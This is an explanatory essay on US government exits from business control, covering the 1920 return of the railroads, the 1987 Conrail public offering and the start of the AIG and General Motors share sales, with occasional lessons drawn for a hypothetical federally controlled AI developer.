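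Section 206 required lawsuits over events under federal control to be brought against a federal agent rather than the railroad. The President had to name the agent within 30 days. Pending cases continued with the agent as the defendant. The government paid any judgment out of a federal fund, and a winning plaintiff could not seize the railroad's property. Shippers who thought the government had overcharged them had a year to complain to the Commission.

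Congress did not count the 26 months of federal control toward the deadline for suing a railroad company over something it had done before the takeover. Someone who had six months left to sue when the government took over the railroads still had six months left when it gave them back.

The two-year limit on suing the government was reasonable for train wrecks, because the victims know about them at once. It would work less well for an AI developer, because if someone stole a copy of the model weights during federal control, the people harmed might not find out for years.

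### Who paid for the improvements

The 1918 act let the President order a railroad to build new track, yards or stations and lend it the money. Railroads could raise little themselves at the time. Government figures cited in *United States v. Guar. Trust Co. of NY* (Brandeis, 1930), a Supreme Court opinion about one railroad's unpaid debts, show that the Railroad Administration spent about $1.14 billion on additions and improvements, of which the companies raised only some $140 million.

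The difficulty was deciding when the companies should repay the government. If the government had demanded the money on March 1, or deducted it from what it owed the companies, many would have had no money left to run trains.

Section 207 therefore limited the deduction. The President added up what each railroad owed for betterments, its other debts, and what the government owed it. He could subtract the railroad's debts from the government's, but only if that left the railroad enough to pay its interest, taxes and dividends from the control period, plus working cash of at least a twenty-fourth of its 1919 operating expenses, or about half a month's worth. If the railroad asked, any remaining betterment debt became a loan for up to ten years at 6% interest. Other remaining debts were due within a year, at the same rate.

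Suppose the government had built $6 million of new track for a railroad and still owed it $4 million in yearly payments. If the railroad needed $3 million of that for its protected expenses, the President could hold back only $1 million. The railroad would receive the $3 million in cash, owe $5 million for the track, and pay $300,000 a year in interest until it repaid the loan.

A railroad might not have wanted the track the government built. A new yard beside an army camp, for example, could be useless once the soldiers had gone home. The 1918 act let a company claim for any loss caused by an improvement the President had ordered. If the two sides could not agree on the amount, the claim went to the same referees and court as disputes over the yearly payments. This arrangement seems sensible because the company normally pays for what the government builds but can object if the government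 built for its own purposes.

### Six months of guaranteed income

On March 1 the companies would lose the yearly payments and have to rely on what their trains earned, at rates the government had set. These earnings had fallen well short of the payments. The large railroads' net earnings were about $516 million in 1919, according to the Federal Reserve Board memorandum. If the companies had gone straight from the payments to relying on their own earnings, some could not have paid the interest on their bonds.

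Section 209 gave the railroad companies six more months of guaranteed income, from March to August 1920. A company had to accept in writing by March 15. The government then guaranteed the company operating income for the half-year of at least half its yearly payment under federal control. In return, the company had to hand over anything it earned above that amount.

A railroad that had been receiving $10 million a year would have had a guaranteed income of $5 million for the six months.

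| Railroad's own operating income for the six months | Guaranteed income | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $5 million | Treasury pays the railroad $2 million |
| $6 million | $5 million | Railroad pays the Treasury $1 million |

The one exception was that a railroad could keep as much of the excess as it needed to cover its fixed charges, mainly interest and rent. If the railroad that earned $6 million had fixed charges of $5.6 million, it could keep $600,000 of the $1 million excess and would pay the Treasury the other $400,000.

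During those months a company that accepted had very little financial reason to control its costs. If it was on course to earn $3 million and found a way to save $500,000, the Treasury's payment fell by $500,000 and the company was no better off. If it was on course to earn $6 million, the Treasury usually took the saving. To guard against part of this danger, Congress required the Commission to strike out unreasonable charges and to limit how much maintenance a company could count as an expense, since otherwise the company could have rebuilt its track at public expense. But an accountant probably could not have detected a manager who did not try very hard.

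Section 208 also kept existing rates in force until someone lawfully changed them, and it barred railroads from lowering any rate before September 1 without the Commission's approval. Otherwise, a railroad with a guaranteed income could have cut its rates to take traffic from a rival and let the Treasury make up the loss.

The guaranty eventually cost about $536 million. *Rail Guarantee Will Cost U. S. $600,000,000*, a newspaper report from December 1920, had given the Treasury secretary's estimate, and the Federal Reserve Board memorandum put the cost at $650 million three months later. The final cost was more than half of a year's guaranteed payments during the war, so the railroads as a group seem to have earned nothing from operations in those six months.

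The Commission used the time to raise rates in the summer of 1920, just before the guaranty ended. According to the memorandum, the Commission gave railroad executives practically everything they had asked for. The large railroads' net earnings still fell to $62 million in 1920, and they were running at an operating loss by January 1921. A sharp recession had begun in the meantime, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on how the government returned the lines. The memorandum also proposed merging the railroads into a single federally chartered company, which may have biased its account. One of the memorandum's suggestions was a board of fifteen, divided equally among stockholders, labor and the public, which was fairly close to what Plumb had wanted.

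The owners probably got back less control than they seemed to. The managers were mostly the same people as before. *Statement of Mr. H. E. Byram* describes how Byram became president of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul in October 1917, ran it for the government as federal manager, and became its president again on March 1, 1920. But the Commission decided what the railroads could charge, and the 1920 act created a nine-member Railroad Labor Board to decide wage disputes. According to the memorandum, wages made up 60% to 65% of the price of rail transport, and the board was in practice setting them. Byram's railroad went bankrupt five years after its return, and a court made him one of the receivers who ran it for its creditors.

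### New loans

Section 210 created a $300 million fund to make loans to railroads and pay court judgments against the federal agent. A railroad could apply within two years of the end of federal control and borrow at 6% for up to five years, a limit Congress extended to fifteen years in June 1920. The Commission had to find that the company needed the money to serve the public and could reasonably be expected to repay it. Under the June version, it also had to find that the company could not get the money elsewhere. The loans were therefore for railroads that the Commission thought were sound but banks would not lend to, and probably few railroads met both conditions for long.

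The Commission misjudged the Minneapolis & St. Louis. The railroad borrowed about $1.4 million in April 1921 to pay off some old bonds and went into receivership in July 1923. The government claimed a total of about $2.9 million from it, including notes under section 207 and an overpayment of its guaranteed income. The government argued that it should be paid first, citing an old law that put the United States ahead of all other creditors when a debtor was insolvent.

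The Supreme Court refused to give the federal loans priority over a railroad's other debts. Brandeis explained that investors were already reluctant to buy railroad bonds in 1920, and that Congress had passed Title II to support the companies until they could borrow normally again. Giving every federal loan priority would have hurt the companies the loans were supposed to help, by making their existing bonds less valuable and their suppliers less willing to give them credit. Congress had meant the government to rely on the collateral it took for each loan.

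This is close to the opposite of the Treasury's position at Fannie Mae, where the government's claim comes first. Under the railroad approach, taxpayers could lose money on companies that failed, and they could also wait a long time to be repaid. The Treasury Department's *Loans made under sec. 210 of transportation act of 1920* (1932) reported to the Senate what each railroad still owed twelve years after the return.

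### The recapture of excess earnings

Congress also claimed a share of the railroads' future profits, in a part of the act that was separate from Title II and had no end date. Section 422 required the Commission to set rates that would let the railroads, as a whole or in regional groups, earn a fair return on the value of their property. Congress set this return at 5.5% for the first two years and allowed the Commission to add another 0.5% for improvements. TIME reported that the Commission later chose 5.75%.

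An average return did not help the weakest lines. Two railroads connecting the same cities had to charge about the same, or shippers would all have used the cheaper one. A rate high enough to keep a badly placed line in business would give its better-placed rival a very large profit. Congress therefore took back some of that profit, a policy that became known as recapture.

A railroad that earned more than 6% on the value of its property in a year had to put half of the excess in a reserve and pay the other half to the Commission. For example, a railroad with property worth $100 million and income of $9 million had an excess of $3 million, so it put $1.5 million in its reserve and paid $1.5 million to the Commission. The railroad could draw on the reserve for interest, dividends and rent in years when it earned less than 6%. Once the reserve reached 5% of the property's value, or $5 million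 in this example, the railroad could spend its half of any further excess as it liked. The Commission used its half to make loans to railroads and to buy equipment to lease to them.

The Dayton-Goose Creek, a small railroad in Texas, challenged the clause as a taking of property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in January 1924, holding in *Dayton-Goose Creek Ry. Co. v. ICC* that a railroad has no constitutional right to more than a fair return. The Court added that the statute made the railroad a trustee for the excess from the moment it received the money, so the company had never owned what the government was taking. After paying, the railroad still kept a return of about 8% on its property.

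The trustee argument looks circular, because it allows Congress to avoid taking someone's money by declaring beforehand that the money is not theirs. It works better for railroads than it would for most companies, because the Commission could have prevented the profit by lowering the railroad's rates, and the Court treated recapture as equivalent. No agency sets an AI developer's prices, so a court might not accept a recapture clause for an AI developer as easily.

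Recapture failed for a more practical reason. It applied to earnings above 6% of a railroad's value, and TIME's *Rail Earnings* described the basis for calculating that value as in dispute. A railroad that persuaded the Commission or a court to double its valuation could earn twice as much before it owed anything. In 1929 the Supreme Court set aside one of the Commission's recapture orders because the Commission had not properly considered the cost of rebuilding the property at current prices.

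Then the Depression removed most of the profits. By the Interstate Commerce Commission's count, railroads with nearly three quarters of the main companies' mileage failed to earn their fixed charges in 1932. In June 1933 Congress retroactively repealed recapture in the *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933*. The Commission had to drop its pending cases and could collect nothing more for past years, so railroads that had spent the 1920s disputing their valuations instead of paying never had to pay. The Treasury divided the fund among the railroads that had paid into it, in proportion to their payments.

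The design was partly at fault. The government's share depended on the value of each railroad, which the railroad had every reason to dispute, and collecting that share could take years. An AI developer would be even harder to value, because a railroad consists mostly of physical assets that an engineer can count.

### The cost and the last claims

James Davis, a later director general, estimated the cost in a report to President Coolidge. According to TIME's summary, the government's expenses exceeded its receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months of federal control. The $536 million for the guaranty brings the total to about $1.66 billion. This total excludes the railroads' debts to the government, which were about $1.5 billion in 1921 according to the Federal Reserve Board memorandum. The government could hope to recover most of that money.

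The operating loss does not show that the government ran the trains badly. The expenses must have included the yearly payments to the owners, because the large railroads still had positive net earnings in 1919. Congress had based those payments on three fairly good years, and wages and prices then rose. The 1918 act gave the President the power to raise rates further to cover the difference. To the extent that he did not, taxpayers were paying part of the cost of shipping freight. It is hard to say how much of the loss was waste and how much was subsidy.

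The owners wanted more. According to Davis, they claimed about $768 million for inadequate maintenance of their property, which the government had promised to return in "substantially as good repair." Under the 1918 act, both sides had to consider what each railroad had spent on maintenance before the war and the condition of its property at the start and end of federal control. But prices had risen steeply, so the government could spend as much as the owner used to and get fewer new rails and ties, and both sides could claim to be applying the standard. Few railroads probably had good enough records of their track's condition in December 1917 to settle the argument. A statute for AI developers could avoid some of these disputes by requiring an independent inventory in the first weeks of control.

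Davis had settled with companies owning 80% of the mileage while Warren Harding was President, according to *Uncle Sam as a Railroad Conductor*, a press account of an earlier report. Harding died in August 1923. The Director General of Railroads gave a final report on the companies' claims with the annual report for 1924, so settling the accounts for 26 months of control took almost five years. There were hundreds of companies to settle with, which helps explain why it took so long. The trains ran throughout, and Congress was right to return the railroads before the accounts were settled.

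Even then, some disputes went on. A case before Judge Sanborn, reported in 1931, involved a railroad that had received $12.5 million in advances on its guaranteed income. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists records of Railroad Administration lawsuits and claims that run until 1938.

Final settlements did not always end disputes either. Some railroads sued to recover money that the government had wrongly collected from them over its own wartime transport bills. They had signed settlements with the director general covering all demands "growing out of the federal control of railroads," but in 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the two sides had not intended to include these sums and that the government was still liable for them. If the drafters of an AI statute want settlements to be final, they should require each one to list the kinds of claim it ends.

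## Selling a company the government owns: Conrail, 1981 to 1987

In 1920 the government could return every railroad to its owners. It had to find buyers for Conrail, whose tracks came from seven bankrupt companies that could no longer run them. It also had to decide how much to restrict the company after the sale.

### From bankruptcy to profit

The seven companies, of which Penn Central was the most important, carried nearly half the rail traffic in their regions, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton, 1986). Trucks and barges had taken much of their business, and federal regulation made it slow and difficult to change rates or drop routes that lost money. Congress set up the United States Railway Association to design a smaller system from the bankrupt lines, and created Conrail to run it. Conrail started on April 1, 1976, with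 about 99,000 employees and 17,000 miles of route.

Congress had established Conrail as a private, for-profit company, but the government financed it, buying $3.28 billion of its bonds and preferred stock by 1981. The government also came to hold 85% of the common stock. Conrail's employees got the other 15% in return for concessions on wages and work rules.

The government also had to pay the estates of the bankrupt companies for their lines. A White House briefing published by the Eno Center for Transportation (1980) discussed a settlement with Penn Central of up to $1.5 billion, or $2.16 billion with interest. The government paid the estates a total of about $2.8 billion between 1981 and 1985, after Conrail had been running trains on their property for at least five years.

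The planners had expected Conrail to make a profit by 1980, but it lost about $1.55 billion in its first five years. Congress responded with two laws. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 gave all railroads more freedom to set rates and abandon unprofitable routes. The Northeast Rail Service Act of 1981 dealt mainly with Conrail. Its purposes included ending the federal subsidy "by a date certain" and returning the freight business to private hands (U.S. Code, 1981). Congress relieved Conrail of its commuter trains, exempted it from state taxes, ended a costly promise of lifetime job protection, and called for labor agreements that would save $200 million a year.

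The 1981 act also required the Railway Association to determine, in test periods ending in June and November 1983, whether Conrail would be a profitable railroad. If Conrail passed, the Department of Transportation had to start selling it as a single company; otherwise, the department had to start transferring it in pieces to other railroads.

This condition was better measured than the one Congress wrote for seized factories in 1943, because Congress named the body that would certify the result and gave it dates. Conrail would also leave federal ownership whether it passed or failed, so nobody could keep the government in charge by making sure that it failed. Managers and workers had good reason to want Conrail to pass, since otherwise it would be broken up. Conrail passed, and its profits rose from $39 million in 1981 to $500 million in 1984.

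The 1981 act let the Secretary of Transportation sell Conrail unless both houses of Congress passed a resolution against the plan. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not veto executive decisions this way. Thompson (1985), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes Senator John Danforth's conclusion that the sale now needed a new law, partly because of the ruling and partly because older laws had to be changed to fit the sale. Opponents could therefore stop a sale by keeping one house from voting for it, instead of needing a majority in both houses to vote against it.

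### One buyer or many

The department approached about 112 possible buyers in the winter of 1983 to 1984 and received 15 bids. One came from Conrail's unions, which offered $500 million in cash that they would have borrowed entirely against Conrail's own assets. The three finalists were an investment group led by the hotel owner J.W. Marriott, the Alleghany Corporation, and Norfolk Southern, which owned two large railroads operating mostly in the South.

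In February 1985 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole chose Norfolk Southern as the buyer. It would pay $1.2 billion in cash for the government's 85% stake, give up the tax deductions Conrail had accumulated from years of losses, and accept five years of covenants on investment, maintenance and service. The government would cancel the $3.3 billion Conrail technically owed it.

Dole (1985), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, told a House subcommittee that Conrail was "still a fragile company" and needed a wealthy parent company. Much of its profit came from special treatment that would end when federal ownership ended. *Giving Conrail a Green Light* (Gattuso, 1985), a Heritage Foundation report, gave the Federal Railroad Administration's estimates of what Conrail would have earned if it had paid state taxes, normal wages, and the job protection benefits that the government was covering.

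| Year | Reported profit | Estimated profit without the special treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $39 million | Loss of $55 million |
| 1982 | $174 million | Loss of $146 million |
| 1983 | $313 million | $37 million |
| 1984 | About $500 million | $312 million |

The adjusted profits were much smaller, but they were rising just as fast, so they give less support than they first seem to for Dole's view that Conrail was weak.

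Conrail's own managers wanted a public offering. Dole objected that their plan would take at least $300 million out of the company and commit it to paying $126 million a year in dividends, when the Railway Association expected it to have only about $40 million a year in spare cash. Gattuso added that an offering would change Conrail's owners without bringing it new money, that it could take a year to organize, and that the government might be left with a minority of the shares if the public did not buy them all. The only comparable American offering had been Ford's in 1956, so nobody could predict Conrail's price with much confidence.

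A legal argument also favored selling to one buyer, because the government could write covenants into the contract and would know who had to keep them. The U.S. Department of Transportation warned that a public offering gave no such protection, since anyone could buy a controlling interest afterward, "possibly within a few months after closing." Limits on ownership might not prevent this and would lower the price.

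The main objection to Norfolk Southern was that it competed with Conrail. Only three large railroads served the eastern seaboard, and the sale would have combined two of them. Critics predicted higher freight rates and thousands of layoffs. The Justice Department found that the merger would substantially reduce competition in 39 counties, and it insisted that Norfolk Southern give up lines there. Norfolk Southern agreed to let two smaller railroads buy, lease or share about 1,700 miles of track. But competition would depend on whether those two could run the lines profitably, and the Justice Department was unsure they could, so it hired a consulting firm to study the question.

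The price was also a problem. In May 1985 the investment bank Morgan Stanley proposed that a group of firms buy Conrail and resell it to the public, also for $1.2 billion. In December the investment house Allen & Co. and First Boston bid $1.65 billion under a similar plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two companies submitted a new bid for Conrail* (1985). Dole said the new bid "appears flawed in numerous respects," but it made $1.2 billion look low. In May 1986 she persuaded Norfolk Southern to raise its offer to the government to $1.9 billion, with another $375 million for the employees' shares and claims.

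Dole had told the subcommittee a year earlier that no better opportunity would come along, but waiting raised the offer by more than half. In *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, Dole (1986) attributed the increase to lower interest rates, a higher stock market, and a $360 million surplus in Conrail's pension plan, whose value would now go to the government. The rival bid presumably helped too. The increase was partly luck, and a recession could easily have lowered the offer.

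The dispute was largely about whether Conrail could survive alone. Dayton's study for the CBO forecast its traffic, income, investment and cash for ten years, once with steady economic growth and once with a severe recession in 1987 and 1988. In both cases an independent Conrail could maintain its track and pay its taxes, bills and dividends, though in the recession case about 65% of the dividends would have to come from savings. Dayton also argued that if Conrail was profitable, the covenants Norfolk Southern had accepted were largely redundant, because a railroad that makes money on its lines will keep running them without a promise to do so. If he was right, the government would have accepted a lower price in return for protection it hardly needed.

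The study came out in August 1986, too late to have had much influence. The Senate had approved the Norfolk Southern sale in February. In June, John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, announced that his committee would not pass it. He thought a public offering could raise more money and would avoid the harm to competition. The Los Angeles Times' *Norfolk Southern Cancels Its Offer to Acquire Conrail* (1986) reports that the company withdrew on August 22, citing the opposition in Congress and changes in the tax laws. Dole endorsed a public offering at once. Danforth, who had steered the merger through the Senate, was willing to consider one as the "second-best alternative."

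Congress therefore never voted on the two plans side by side. The House would not accept the merger, which left the offering. The offering also had broader support. The Heritage Foundation's *Selling Conrail*, published that August, suggested that managers, employees and shippers who opposed a sale might drop their opposition if they could buy shares on attractive terms.

A government that owned an AI developer would probably face the same choice more starkly. Hardly any single buyer could afford the whole company at a valuation near the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic was seeking in 2026, and those that could would mostly be other technology companies with their own AI businesses. Selling to one of them would raise Dingell's objection.

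### The price and the cash

The Conrail Privatization Act, which became law on October 21, 1986, listed four purposes for the sale (U.S. Code, 1986). The first three were to provide for Conrail's long-term viability, continue its rail service in the Northeast and Midwest, and protect the public interest in a sound rail system. The fourth was to bring in as much money as possible, but only "to the extent not inconsistent with such purposes." Congress thus put the first three goals ahead of money without ranking them against each other. In 1981 it had listed service, competitive bidding and the return to taxpayers without ranking any of them, so Dole and her critics could each claim to be following that list.

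Before selling any shares, the Secretary had to find that the sale of the whole federal stake would bring in an "adequate amount." Her goal was at least $2 billion, including any cash that Conrail paid the government beforehand. No court could review her finding.

The House bill was stricter. It set a minimum price of $1.7 billion, plus $300 million in cash from Conrail, according to Gattuso (1986) in *The Conrail Sale*. The final act kept the same total but made it a goal. A fixed minimum protects taxpayers from a bad bargain, but it can also stop a sale over a small shortfall. Barring court challenges had a practical purpose, since few people would buy shares if a lawsuit might later undo the sale, but it also meant that nobody could challenge a price that was plainly too low. Congress did let the General Accounting Office (GAO), its audit agency, examine the accounts of the sale and report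 on them.

Conrail had about $1 billion in cash in 1986. Congress required it to pay the Treasury $200 million within 30 days, and let the Secretary of Transportation take up to $100 million more if the company could afford it. In February 1987 Secretary Dole took the full additional $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Dole Requires Payment of $100 Million from Conrail to the U.S. Treasury* (1987). The banks running the sale had advised that this would bring the government the most money.

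The government gained much less than the $300 million it collected. Taking $100 million out of a company should lower the value of its shares by about $100 million. The government owned 85% of the shares, so for every $100 million it collected, it could expect to receive about $85 million less from the sale. The other $15 million came from the employees, who owned the rest. By this reasoning, the whole $300 million left the government only about $45 million better off.

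In return for the cash, the government gave back all its Conrail bonds and preferred stock, which Conrail canceled. The offering could hardly have worked otherwise, because Conrail could not pay a dividend on common stock until it had retired the preferred stock, and Dayton did not expect it to do so before 1996.

The same kind of claim has kept new investors away from Fannie Mae. Canceling it was easier at Conrail because the government owned most of the common stock and so got most of the benefit back through a higher share price. The Treasury could gain a similar stake in Fannie Mae by exercising its warrants first, but private shareholders would still receive about a fifth of the benefit, which would be much larger than at Conrail.

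Congress also treated Conrail as a new company for tax purposes, as if it had just bought all its assets at the sale price. Gattuso cited an estimate that the House version of this change would add $200 million to Conrail's tax bill in the first year alone. He worried that the tax change and the cash payments together would put investors off.

### Five years of covenants

Gattuso had argued in 1985 that the government could not easily impose covenants on thousands of individual shareholders. Congress solved this by imposing the covenants on Conrail itself by statute, so they applied no matter who owned the shares. They ran for five years from October 1986.

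Conrail had to spend at least $500 million a year on capital projects, or the amount of its depreciation if that was higher. Its board could lower the figure if it thought this prudent, but not below $350 million in the first full fiscal year after the sale, $700 million over the first two years, and so on up to $1.75 billion over five. Only these lower minimums were firm requirements. Conrail had planned to invest about $484 million in 1986, so the $500 million figure was close to what it would have spent anyway.

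Conrail also had to keep its property in good repair and could not put off normal maintenance. It could not sell a substantial part of its railroad business. If it got permission to abandon a line, it had to offer the line for sale for 120 days, at 75% of its liquidation value, to anyone who would run connecting trains on it. It had to keep its affirmative action program and its program for buying from minority-owned suppliers. An officer had to certify each year that the company was complying. The act originally restricted dividends too, but Congress repealed that rule in 1989.

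Because of a small timing mistake, the $1.75 billion minimum never took effect. The covenants expired in October 1991, five years after the act passed, but the fifth fiscal year beginning after the March 1987 sale could not have ended before 1992. A drafter can avoid this by running every period from the same date, preferably the date of the sale, because covenants that run from the date of the act could expire before a long-delayed sale takes place.

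One permanent obligation required Conrail to state in its charter that continued rail service in its territory was "a fundamental purpose of the Corporation," and barred it from ever amending or repealing that statement. But a purpose is difficult to enforce, and the clause did not specify which trains Conrail had to run.

### Limits on buyers and the handover of the board

For three years after the sale, no one could hold more than 10% of the votes in Conrail. The employees' stock plan was exempt, as were banks and brokers holding shares for other people. The House had wanted a limit of 7.5% for five years.

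Other large railroads had separate limits. For one year they could not own more than 10% of any class of Conrail's stock or apply to merge with it. For three years they had to vote any shares they held in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so that a rival could invest in Conrail without influencing it. But after the first year the voting rule did not apply to a railroad whose merger the Interstate Commerce Commission had approved.

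It is slightly odd that a competing railroad could have taken over Conrail after one year, while a hotel company would have had to wait three. Congress presumably relied on the Commission to block a merger that would harm competition. Most other buyers didn't need any agency's approval, so a longer ban made sense for them.

The act also dealt with the board, which was later a weak point at General Motors. At Conrail, public shareholders would elect one director for every 12.5% of the federal stake that the government sold, and would gain a majority once it had sold more than half. From July 1987 the board was to have 13 seats, including seats for the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

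| Part of the federal stake sold | Directors elected by the public |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| More than 50% | 8 |
| 100% | 11 |

The increase from four seats to eight is the important step. Without it, public shareholders could have owned most of the stock the government once held while government appointees still ran the company. The table also clearly shows when federal control would end, which was hard to determine for AIG and General Motors. The government would lose control of the board when it had sold just over half its stake.

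Congress planned for a delay in the sale. If the government had not sold more than half its stake by June 1, 1987, a special court that handled cases about Conrail would name three trustees. No one who had worked for Conrail, the Railway Association or the Department of Transportation in the previous 30 months could serve as a trustee. After consulting the Secretary of Transportation, the trustees would appoint eight of the 13 directors. The Secretary would appoint only three.

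A Secretary who delayed would therefore have lost most of her influence over the company. That is a useful incentive to sell promptly, and nothing like it exists at Fannie Mae. But the trustees could not have sold the government's shares, so a Secretary who kept finding the likely price inadequate could have put off the sale indefinitely, and no court could have overruled her. A stronger version would also give the trustees the power to sell.

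The government sold its whole stake in one day, two months before the deadline, so neither the trustees nor the gradual handover was ever really tested.

### Who could enforce the terms

The Secretary could sue to enforce any of the covenants or ownership limits. Private parties could sue only if they had suffered "direct and substantial economic injury", and only over the capital spending rule, the dividend rule while it lasted, or the ownership limits. A factory whose trains ran late because Conrail had neglected the track could not sue under the maintenance covenant, even though it would have known about the problem before the Secretary did.

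All these cases had to go to the special court, which could limit a covenant if enforcing it would substantially impair Conrail's viability. This was a sensible precaution because nobody in 1986 could be sure how a private Conrail would perform, but it also gave Conrail an argument against any covenant that became expensive.

### The sale of March 1987

Congress required the Secretary to choose four to six investment banks to run the sale and to pay them the "absolute minimum amount in fees necessary." She appointed six, with Goldman Sachs in charge. Goldman had advised the department on selling Conrail since 1982. That contract ended on October 19, 1986, because Goldman wanted to take part in the offering, and it won the leading role a month later. Goldman's lawyer was a former chief of staff of the department who had helped draft the act.

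GAO's *Conrail Sale* (1987) found that the department had contacted Goldman or its lawyers several times outside the formal selection process, but concluded that these contacts had not affected the choice and that the process was fair. Goldman had also warned Dole about the risks of a public offering, which a bank seeking the job would have been unlikely to do. Still, a bank that expects to run a sale has an interest in how and when the government sells. A statute could remove the doubt by barring the government's adviser from the later sale, although fewer banks might then want to advise.

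On March 26, 1987, the government sold about 59 million Conrail shares at $28 each, for $1.65 billion. It was the largest initial public offering in American history at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price*. The shares opened at $31.50 and closed at $30.75.

Buyers who paid the offering price therefore gained $2.75 a share, or 9.8%, by the end of the day, which comes to about $162 million on 59 million shares. One trader told the newspaper that the banks "might have priced it a tad low" to make sure the sale was a success. Some discount is hard to avoid when selling an entire railroad at once, and a price slightly too high could have left the government with unsold shares and a public failure. The act also allowed the Secretary to sell only part of the stake at first, which might have brought a better price for the rest. But the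 stock market crashed that October, so waiting could have lost the government money.

The President received a check for $1.58 billion on April 3 (Stars and Stripes, *U.S. Gets $1.58 Billion from Conrail Stock Sale*, 1987). The remaining $70 million or so, roughly 4% of the total, presumably went to fees and other costs. At the ceremony, Dole said the banks' fees were the lowest for any comparable offering (Reagan Library, 1987).

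The government raised $1.95 billion before costs, including the $300 million in cash from Conrail. This was slightly less than the $2 billion goal, but missing it had no consequences because the goal wasn't binding. The House's minimum of $1.7 billion from the shares alone would have required the banks to charge about $28.80 a share, which investors would probably have paid, judging by the first day's trading.

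### Proceeds and public spending

Congress stated in the act that the government had invested over $7 billion in rail service in the Northeast and Midwest. The government got back about 28% of that, or less after adjusting for inflation. This looks like a very poor investment, and critics of the Norfolk Southern offer had made the same comparison.

But a good deal of the money never went into the company. Dayton's study breaks down the spending, which he put at $7.4 billion.

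| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying Conrail's bonds and preferred stock | $3,280 million |
| Settlements with the estates of the bankrupt railroads | $2,777 million |
| Payments to workers who lost jobs or pay | $552 million |
| Loans and grants before Conrail began | $496 million |
| Aid to local rail services | $208 million |
| Transfer of commuter trains | $125 million |

The government recovered about 59% of what it had spent on Conrail's own securities. Some of that money had covered operating losses in the 1970s, which kept trains running but created nothing of value to a buyer in 1987. Gattuso pointed out in 1985 that buyers pay for the income they expect from a company, not for what its previous owner spent on it.

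The government had also stepped in to keep freight moving in a large industrial region, and it succeeded. Whether this was worth the net cost of more than $5 billion after the sale proceeds depends on what would have happened to the region's factories and mines without the trains, which the sale price does not measure.

A fairer test of the sale is whether the government would have done better by keeping Conrail. Dayton estimated that the federal shares in an independent Conrail were worth between $1.1 billion and $5.6 billion, with a middle figure of about $3.6 billion. By that standard the government sold cheaply, but $2.8 billion of the middle figure was the railroad's estimated value ten years later, discounted to the present at only 2% a year above inflation. Investors would have wanted a much higher return from a railroad with such a short record of profits. At 8%, the $2.8 billion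 falls to about $1.6 billion.

Dayton's other method, which multiplied Conrail's expected profits by the usual ratio of share prices to profits at other railroads, gave a middle figure of $2.8 billion. Even at the first day's closing price, the shares the government had sold were worth only about $1.8 billion. Investors in general were therefore less hopeful about Conrail than Dayton was, and the banks' cautious pricing explains only a small part of the gap.

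### The division of Conrail

Conrail stayed independent for about ten years. In October 1996 its managers agreed to merge with CSX, another large eastern railroad. Norfolk Southern, which still wanted Conrail, made a hostile bid of $9.15 billion, or $100 a share (*Norfolk Southern Ups Ante For Conrail*, The Spokesman-Review). By then the ownership limits and the five-year covenants had expired.

Conrail's board favored CSX, but in January 1997 the shareholders refused to waive a Pennsylvania takeover law that obstructed the deal. Norfolk Southern had raised its bid to $115 a share, or $10.5 billion in total, according to Railway Gazette. In March, its article *Conrail to be broken up* reported that the two bidders would divide Conrail between them. They paid $10.2 billion, according to Trains' *Five mind-blowing Conrail facts*.

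This was more than five times what all of Conrail's shares had been worth at the 1987 offering price. The government did not necessarily lose the difference, because share prices in general had risen steeply, private managers had had ten years to improve the company, and two rivals had bid against each other for it. But the increase shows that Dole was too pessimistic in 1985 about Conrail's prospects as an independent railroad.

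The Department of Transportation was right that a public offering could not permanently keep Conrail out of a competitor's hands, since the limits in the act only postponed a takeover. But the eventual outcome was probably better for shippers than the 1985 plan to sell Conrail to Norfolk Southern. Either way, the East would have had two large railroads instead of three, but dividing Conrail between CSX and Norfolk Southern left them more evenly matched than if Norfolk Southern had taken all of it.

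An AI developer sold to the public could attract a rival's bid much sooner than Conrail did. Three years is a short time for a railroad, but it covers several generations of AI models, so a three-year limit might outlast the technology that made the company worth protecting. If Congress mainly feared who might own the company's future models, however, even a ten-year limit would only delay the problem.

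Conrail still exists and runs nearly 1,200 miles of track for the two railroads in northern New Jersey, in the area around Philadelphia and southern New Jersey, and in Detroit. The railroads kept those lines in common because sole ownership would have given one an advantage over the other.

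## Selling shares taken in a rescue: AIG and General Motors

The government sold all its Conrail shares in one day. It took 19 months to sell its AIG shares and just over three years to sell its General Motors shares. It had acquired both stakes in a crisis, under a law that Congress had written mainly for another purpose.

### The 2008 rescue law

In October 2008 the U.S. Congress passed the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on "troubled assets." Most of the definition covered mortgages and securities tied to them, but it also included any other financial instrument the Treasury thought it had to buy to keep markets stable. The Treasury used this clause to put money into AIG and General Motors.

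Congress set a deadline for buying assets but none for selling them. Section 120 ended the Treasury's power to buy on December 31, 2009, unless the Treasury Secretary certified that an extension was necessary. He did, which allowed purchases for up to two years after the act passed. Section 106 exempted assets the Treasury already owned from this deadline, so the Treasury could hold them indefinitely. According to CBO (2024), the last repayment arrived in September 2023, almost 13 years after the power to buy expired.

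Section 106 also let the Secretary sell the assets at any time and price. Section 113 required him to hold them "until such time as the Secretary determines that the market is optimal," and then sell at the price he thought would bring the government the highest return.

These instructions make sense for a mortgage bond, which eventually matures even if a good time to sell never comes, and which gives the Treasury no say in running a company. Shares never mature, and a majority owner can choose the board. For AIG and General Motors, section 113 therefore amounted to an instruction to keep control until the Treasury could sell at a good price.

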